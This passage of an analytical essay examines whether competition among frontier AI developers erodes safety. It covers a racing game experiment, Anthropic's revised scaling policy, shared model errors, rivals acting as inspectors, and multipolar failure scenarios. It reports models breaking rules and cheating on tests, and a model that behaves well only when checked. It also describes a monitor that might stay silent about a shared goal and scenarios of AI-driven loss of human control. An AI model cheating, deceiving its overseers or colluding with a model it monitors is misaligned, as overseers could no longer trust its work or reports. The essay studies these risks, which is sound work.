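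Because the prize is much larger than the payments per round, a player does best by finishing just ahead of a careful rival. In a nine-round game against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. Even with the maximum risk set at 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to 99. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they tie and run the full risk. The last column of the table shows their expected payoff in that case. If both always choose Safe, the expected payoff is 59 units each.

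| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected payoff if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also measured each participant's appetite for risk by offering a choice of six gambles, and the choice did not predict how often that person played Unsafe.

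The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the 60% group, but the comparison is unreliable. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in the analyses that controlled for nationality and other traits. At a 10% maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe also do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe was not clearly reckless.

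The paper emphasises findings from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after the planned ones failed. Players tended to copy their opponents. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe, that chance would have been about 65% had the opponent chosen Unsafe instead. The researchers had preregistered a type of model that allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. In that type of model, the chance rose only to about 57%, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start.

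The effect in the paper's title has the weakest support. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in one of the two full models and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in the other, which leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead, not behind, were more likely to choose it again. Simpler models that average over all these situations show no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

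The experiment also cannot show that competition made players less careful, because every player had a rival. A useful control group would be lone players who are guaranteed the 100 units and still earn 1 unit for each Safe round and 2 for each Unsafe one. They would do best by always choosing Safe, even in the 10% group. If they chose Unsafe much less often than the 56–64% in the table, the difference would measure the effect of rivalry. If they chose it nearly as often, confusion or boredom would explain the Unsafe choices better than rivalry does.

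Players' recklessness also did not hurt anyone else in the game. A player who held back and lost was safe, whereas a developer that holds back can still die in a catastrophe its rival causes. In Tan's model, that exposure is why the danger fails to deter developers, so the game may understate the pressure on companies. It may also overstate the pressure, because people who gamble with £2 of their own might be more careful with other people's lives. The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that people in a race respond to what their rival does, and that increasing the risk to themselves does not reliably make them careful.

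### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. It would first try temporary protections. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security against theft, delete its parameters. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until that model's security was good enough. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level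 researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached that threshold, the company would have to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

A footnote made all of this conditional. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

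Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The second group now includes both security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves and the argument that a model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

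The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The first commitment resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI development, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But it may never apply while leads last only weeks. The capability threshold may be close, if METR's rough estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled is right.

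Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its default. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if others failed to match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The experiment shows why a starting point can matter. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, two players who start with Safe and then copy each other choose Safe for the whole game, while two who start with Unsafe and follow the same copying rule always choose Unsafe. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's present safeguards are well above nothing.

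Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it was responding to competition it expected. It kept that sentence in July in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

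Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the new policy. It said that its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger, and that governments had been slow to act. It also said it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as a standard for security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible" to meet.

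A developer without rivals would find the tests just as ambiguous and the security standard just as hard to meet. It could wait for better methods without losing its place, however, so competition makes the same problems harder to handle by making delay riskier for the developer. The promise was also close to taking effect. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold. A company with no competitors might also abandon a burdensome promise just before having to keep it.

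In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought press accounts blaming competitive pressure were oversimplified but not wrong. Competition was probably a cause, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that it would have kept the promise with fewer competitors. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In November, despite the competition, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

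### Permission to match a careless rival

All three leading developers have at some point reserved the right to do less if others do less.

| Developer and date | What would allow weaker safeguards | What the developer promises in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
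| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the risk of severe harm and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | No specific promise attached to the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of the three, because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that it still drew criticism. Google DeepMind's clause was the broadest. The company argued that some precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, so its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind (2025) published a revised framework in September 2025 and added to it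 in April 2026.

These clauses resemble Polborn's equilibrium, in which no developer is more careful than the least careful one. They also depend on an assumption Anthropic stated in its footnote, that its own model would add little risk once a rival has created the danger. This is often true for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help with a weapon from one model gains little from a second. The assumption is much less convincing for misalignment. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a second developer releases a system with an independent 10% chance, the total risk rises from 10% to 19%. The second system adds 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the 10 it would add if the rival did not exist. The increase would be small only if the two systems were likely to fail together.

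The companies wrote these exceptions before needing them, which is good evidence that they expect competitive pressure but not evidence that this pressure has already lowered a safeguard. Anthropic's statements in February and July imply that the circumstances in which it would use such an exception had not yet arisen.

### Pressure towards more care

Companies have also copied one another's precautions. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Competition for a good reputation may have helped the practice spread, since a developer that publishes nothing now stands out.

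But governments were also pushing companies to adopt safety frameworks. Anthropic noted that its policy helped satisfy commitments it had made at the White House in 2023 and, alongside other companies, in connection with an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Some companies might have published a framework because they had promised governments they would, regardless of what their rivals did. California, New York and the European Union have since written some form of safety framework into law. OpenAI says its voluntary framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

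Companies can also copy each other's weaker promises. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its revision as an excuse to weaken theirs, without adding public risk reports to compensate. One rule in Anthropic's new policy works against this. If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay a release.

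Customers may reward caution more directly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mainly argues that competition could make companies invest too little in safety, but it also describes incentives to invest more. Buyers who can tell that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or go elsewhere. Accidents damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits and regulation. Being first may also be worth less than companies suppose, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

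Competition works best at correcting faults that buyers can see, such as a coding model cheating to pass tests, because unhappy customers can switch to a competitor. But a model that behaves well when someone is checking and pursues other goals the rest of the time would look like an excellent product. This kind of fault becomes harder for both buyers and developers to detect as models get better at telling tests from real use.

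Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. An AI takeover would be the extreme case, because nearly all the victims would be people who were not the developer's customers. Commercial pressure should therefore make models more dependable in everyday work, but this helps against misalignment only to the extent that the same methods also fix faults that nobody can see.

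Some safeguards are cheap enough that developers can adopt them with little loss of speed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost to the business was reasonable. It has remained at the frontier since. This counts against the idea that any serious precaution makes a developer fall behind the frontier, although we don't know how Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Precautions against misalignment could still be much more expensive.

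Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, goes further on misalignment. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and they would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

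Microsoft is not among the three leading developers, so a simple theory that trailing firms become reckless would not predict such a code. Competition may even have encouraged it, since businesses have obvious reasons to prefer software they can stop. But concern about the risk or hope of influencing regulators would explain it equally well, and Microsoft has given up little for the draft so far. A better test will come when a model trained under the code refuses profitable work that a rival's model will do, and Microsoft has to decide whether to keep the rule.

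### Separating competition from everything else that changed

The time a developer spends testing each model would be a more direct measure of competitive pressure than its policies, which describe what it intends to do, because cutting testing time is one of the simplest ways to trade safety for speed. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval risked rushed, lower-quality work. Its most recent round had finished three days late. In February 2026, it reported that studies of biological risk, including a long laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

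In both cases, testing has struggled to keep up with new models. A lone developer releasing models at the same speed would have the same problem, so neither case shows that a rival caused it. The longer interval could have improved safety if the tests became more thorough.

Comparing a company's safety policies from 2023 and 2026 would not isolate the effect of competition either. Anthropic notes that models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy, and that they now use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. Over the same period, political attention moved towards economic competitiveness, and simple tests stopped producing clear results. Any of these changes could have led a company to alter its safety policy, even if no new competitors had appeared.

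Comparing individual releases would be more informative. For each one, researchers would need to know how many days testing lasted, how much staff and computing power it used, what safeguards were in place and how far the developer was ahead of its nearest rival. If rivalry leads developers to cut corners, the same developer should test models of similar capability for longer when it is comfortably ahead. The order of the top three changes often enough to provide some variation in their leads. But a developer may be ahead because it cut its testing short, so the most useful cases would be those in which a rival's unexpected release reduced its lead.

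Even that would measure only the effect of a smaller lead, and extra developers might matter in other ways. To measure the effect of the number of developers, researchers would have to follow the existing developers before and after a newcomer reached the frontier, and compare them with developers in a market it did not enter. Such a comparison group would be hard to find, because three companies sell to much the same customers around the world.

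## More developers as more chances of failure and more checks on failure

The number of developers could change the risk even if competition didn't change how careful each one was. Each developer might produce a misaligned system, but might also notice a rival's misaligned system or help to stop it. Which effect is larger depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and whether different developers' systems tend to fail together.

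### One failure or most of them

Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of producing a system able to cause a catastrophe, and one developer's failure makes another's no more likely. All of them avoid failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10% and five developers fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. But if all five rely on the same method, and that method has a 10% chance of being flawed, they all fail or all succeed together, and the risk stays at 10%. If well-behaved systems can restrain misaligned ones, so that a catastrophe requires most systems to fail, the risk with five independent developers is less than 1%, the chance that three or more of them fail.

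| Developers, each with a 10% risk | Independent failures, one is enough | Independent failures, most must fail | All fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 10% |

Real developers' failures are probably partly correlated. Suppose half of each developer's 10% risk comes from a flaw that all five share, and the other half is its own. Compared with full independence, the chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 27%, but the chance that most of them fail rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Shared flaws therefore reduce the risk if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but increase it if the other developers could have contained that failure, because this check depends on their systems going wrong in different ways.

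A well-behaved majority is also likely only if each developer is more likely to succeed than to fail. If *p* is 60%, the chance that most of five systems fail is 68%, so five developers are riskier than one even when a catastrophe requires a majority to fail. A *p* this high is plausible, since by Christiano's estimate a developer relying on any single current approach to control would have a *p* of at least 50%.

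The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but in most of the race models it changes with the number of rivals. If any single failure is enough, five independent developers would each have to cut their risk to 2.1% to be as safe together as one developer with a 10% risk. The formula counts only faulty systems, though some losses could occur without any single system being at fault.

### Whether well-behaved systems could contain a misaligned one

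Let *c* be the chance that other developers' systems stop a misaligned one before it does lasting harm. The risk from *n* independent developers is then 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. A lone developer has no rivals to contain its system, so its risk is still *p*. With *p* at 10%, two developers are safer than one if they contain at least 49% of failures, and five are safer than one if they contain at least 79%. If five developers contain 90%, the total risk is about 5%, half that of a lone developer.

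Whether well-behaved AI systems can contain a misaligned one depends on whether attack is easier than defence. In computer security, a defender can find and repair weaknesses in its own software before an attacker arrives, so well-behaved systems with more computing power might keep a misaligned one out. An engineered disease would be harder to contain, because a single release could spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. Four well-behaved systems would therefore be little help if a fifth, misaligned system could release one.

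Well-behaved systems may also face restrictions that a misaligned one ignores, such as needing permission to use other people's computers and perhaps waiting for a human to approve each step. But people could help them. Humans who could never defeat a superintelligence alone might decide a contest between two evenly matched ones by giving the friendlier one factories, electricity and legal authority.

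If a fast takeoff lets the leader's system overpower every other, the risk is *p* regardless of how many rivals the leader has. Extra developers then add neither chances of failure nor checks on it, and they affect the outcome only by changing how careful the leader is. A slow takeoff gives each system more opportunity to fail and to contain the others.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

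The same formula applies to developers' judgement. Suppose several developers could each release a dangerous system, and all care only about the common good. Some will still overestimate how safe it is, and it takes only one of them to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

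In their model, each of *N* agents estimates an action's value with some random error and takes the action if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one agent takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is now the chance that a single agent wrongly thinks it beneficial. If the true value is one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) below zero, a single agent makes this mistake 16% of the time, but at least one of four agents makes it about half the time, and at least one of six about 65% of the time.

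One of the paper's historical examples is rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of agricultural land.

The curse is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if independent voters are each right more often than not, a majority of them is more reliable than any one. With the same 16% error rate, a majority of five developers would approve the harmful release only 3% of the time, but if each could act alone, at least one would go ahead with it 58% of the time. Having more developers can therefore improve joint decisions while making separate decisions more dangerous.

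Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such agents should share their evidence or defer to the group. An agent that can do neither should consider what its estimate would mean if everyone else had decided against acting. If the true values of possible actions vary about as much as the errors in the agents' estimates, then with two agents, each should act only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. A later reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, stresses that rational agents can allow for the curse, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such.

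Developers may find this kind of restraint difficult because a company that profits from a release has a reason to go ahead even when it thinks the release is bad for the world. This adds to the problem of honest error. Tan presents his result about developers who distrust their rivals' safety work as a version of the curse, but those developers rush to keep somebody else from going first, whereas agents under the original curse would go ahead even with no race. The curse is weakened because developers read much of the same research, so their judgements of danger are not independent. If six companies share most of their evidence, the chance that at least one makes a mistake may be closer to the chance for two or three independent companies.

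### How often different companies' models make the same mistakes

Researchers cannot yet measure how often superintelligent systems would fail together, but they can measure how often existing models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, the first with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the second with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even models that err independently would agree more often than the random rate, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

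The overlap grows as models improve. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain most of the trend.

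A correlation makes it possible to estimate how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, three developers would provide 1.7 independent checks and six would provide 2.0. No number could provide more than 2.6.

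All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. But the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often every model fails at once. Suppose three systems each fail 10% of the time and any two fail together 1% of the time, as independent systems would. All three could still fail together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Because there were so few joint failures, the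 true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted one.

Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, Chen found none that all the models got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, joint failures reappeared at a rate of 12.7%. One likely reason is that with only a few options, at least one of 67 models will usually guess right. Controlling a superintelligence is more like an open-ended problem, so the lack of joint failures on multiple-choice questions offers little reassurance.

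Wrong answers to exam questions are only a rough guide to misaligned goals, and tests of cheating are a better one. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported results from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. The institute ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five broke the rules to reach the goal, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. Two companies that train their models separately therefore produced the same unwanted behaviour at fairly similar rates.

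Other tests show larger differences. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, maintained by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and noted that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. A developer's choices evidently have a large effect on how often its models cheat, which counts against the idea that all companies must fail together. But failures may still not be independent, because the other models may also cheat on the few tasks where the best model does.

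The evidence therefore shows that developers are not fully independent, at least for ordinary mistakes, but it does not provide a correlation to use in the formula for catastrophe. If misalignment is correlated to a similar degree, the 41% for five developers is too high and the 0.9% is much too low. Choi and colleagues pointed out one advantage of similar systems, which is that a firm can learn about its own product from a rival's accident.

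### Traits that models inherit from other models

Models can share faults partly because developers train some of them on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot, which now has the best open-weight model, accounted for over 3.4 million of those exchanges. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it says it traced some of the activity to particular staff.

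A model trained this way can pick up any habit that shows in the answers it copies, including bad ones. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using the original for weapons or cyberattacks. Distillation can therefore add a developer near the frontier whose model is not fully independent of the original and may have weaker safeguards.

Some traits also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it may start naming cats as its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers. Training on these paraphrases raised a student's preference for the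 teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the effect occurred even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

Unsafe behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another after training on filtered data, although the results varied widely between training runs. The first experiments with number sequences found the effect when teacher and student had the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers then train further. This matters most for firms that build on the same open-weight model. Firms that train their own base models should be less exposed, but *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites later work in which traits crossed between model families. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training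 Methods* (2026), misalignment also spread most when the training data came from the teacher's own model family, but much of it still spread when another model had written the data.

The hidden version of the effect may be too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student originally mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the researchers used the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% when they left it out. Developers' shared methods and their open copying of one another's outputs are therefore more plausible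 sources of correlated misalignment than hidden signals.

### Rivals as inspectors

Competitors have the expertise to find faults in one another's systems and a commercial reason to publicise them. In the best documented case so far, a joint project in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI provided GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic provided Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some of their external safeguards to allow the tests.

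PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in how they responded to attempts at misuse. Anthropic published these faults, as one would expect if competition leads companies to check each other. But it could run the tests only because OpenAI agreed to them and made special arrangements, and a company with something to hide could have refused. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to another such arrangement.

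Developers that haven't been invited to examine a rival's model are more likely to expose conduct that harms their own interests. Anthropic investigated the three Chinese developers because they were copying its product, and it had the evidence because they were using its service. It would not have similar evidence of a hidden goal inside a competitor's model.

A developer's failures can also be exposed without a rival. A government body found the cheating that Constantin reported, and it could have tested a lone developer's models too. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the science of such tests and the evaluators' independence. Competitors do give inspectors a basis for comparison. A lone developer whose models cheated in 10% of tests could say that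 nobody knows how to do better, but Google cannot easily say so while OpenAI's rate is 0.8%.

Rivals and outside evaluators have trouble inspecting models that a company uses only internally. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies have often run models internally without safeguards. A misaligned system might do its damage at that stage, particularly in a fast takeoff, when the developer would be using its best model to build the next one. A rival that can inspect only released products would then be too late to prevent the damage.

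A developer can, however, use a competitor's released model to check its own unreleased one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this kind of diversity helps. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether the same claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

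where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they measured a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

If two models each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of them. At the measured correlations, the figure is 4.2% for two models from the same family and 3.3% for two from different families. A second model catches more than half of the first one's errors even if it is from the same family, and one from another company catches only a few more. Halving both error rates within one family would help more, reducing the figure to 2.0%. In the actual data, mixing families made even less difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second type of classifier, same-family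 pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs.

These figures cover only honest mistakes. A monitor that shared the other model's unwanted goal might notice the problem and not report it. The value of using a competitor's model as a monitor therefore also depends on whether different companies' models acquire the same goals, which nobody has measured. If they don't, a competitor's model could be a much more valuable monitor than the small gain in accuracy suggests.

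## Losses that arise from many systems acting together

The formula for independent failures counts faulty systems, so it would put the risk at zero if every system did what its owner asked. Some researchers think people could lose control even then, without any single system seizing power. Firms, governments and individuals might each hand decisions to AI because it did the job better, and together create an economy and a state that people could no longer steer.

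### Firms that trade mostly with each other

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story that starts with several technology companies selling software that advises managers. The software works so well that it soon manages staff directly, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that keep human managers take longer to close deals, so they automate too or fall behind.

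The automated firms find it quickest to deal with each other. Those in raw materials, property, construction and utilities join with robot factories, and together they can meet all their own needs. Critch calls this network a "production web". One of the firms adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself, and within a few years machines have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms.

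Few people object, because goods keep getting cheaper. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. The courts cannot help either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who appear to be better off. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humanity dies out.

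Critch then retells the story with different actors in the roles, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract more of the firms and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off and someone else takes the lead. Correcting or shutting down one firm would achieve little, because competition would push another into its place. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the individual systems.

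Most of the competitors in this scenario buy AI rather than develop it. If the number of frontier developers fell from six to one, thousands of firms could still buy the same software and use it to compete with each other.

Critch's story also assumes that the firms' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training shaped to produce profitable habits. A firm whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but it would have a reason to preserve the oxygen its shareholders need. The ending therefore requires either AI that does not serve its owners or owners who cannot stop competing.

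### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a broader explanation of how people could lose influence. People steer institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because economies, states and cultures have always needed them to function. If AI does the work instead, people lose this second kind of influence, and their votes and purchases become easier to ignore.

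Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If wages shrink, firms have less reason to make things for people. People might stay rich in absolute terms while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, they would have to compete with AI for land and energy, and could no longer afford necessities.

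States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If taxes on wages provided 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that halved wages would cost it 40% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies replaced most of that revenue and wages provided 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil exports and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without answering to taxpayers. The comparison has limits, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was already one before it found the oil.

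Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, spread and consume ideas by themselves, an ideology could do much more harm to people and still survive.

A remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen while each AI system follows its instructions correctly, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

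### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI systems by the systems' objectives and by whether people want the systems to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the American convention, and another to pull over to the left, following the Indian one. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

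In a conflict, systems with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Wars and overfishing are both examples. In a test called GovSim, groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and pricing algorithms can learn to collude even if nobody intends it. German petrol stations began to adopt these algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 9% across all markets with competition, and by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to keep prices high.

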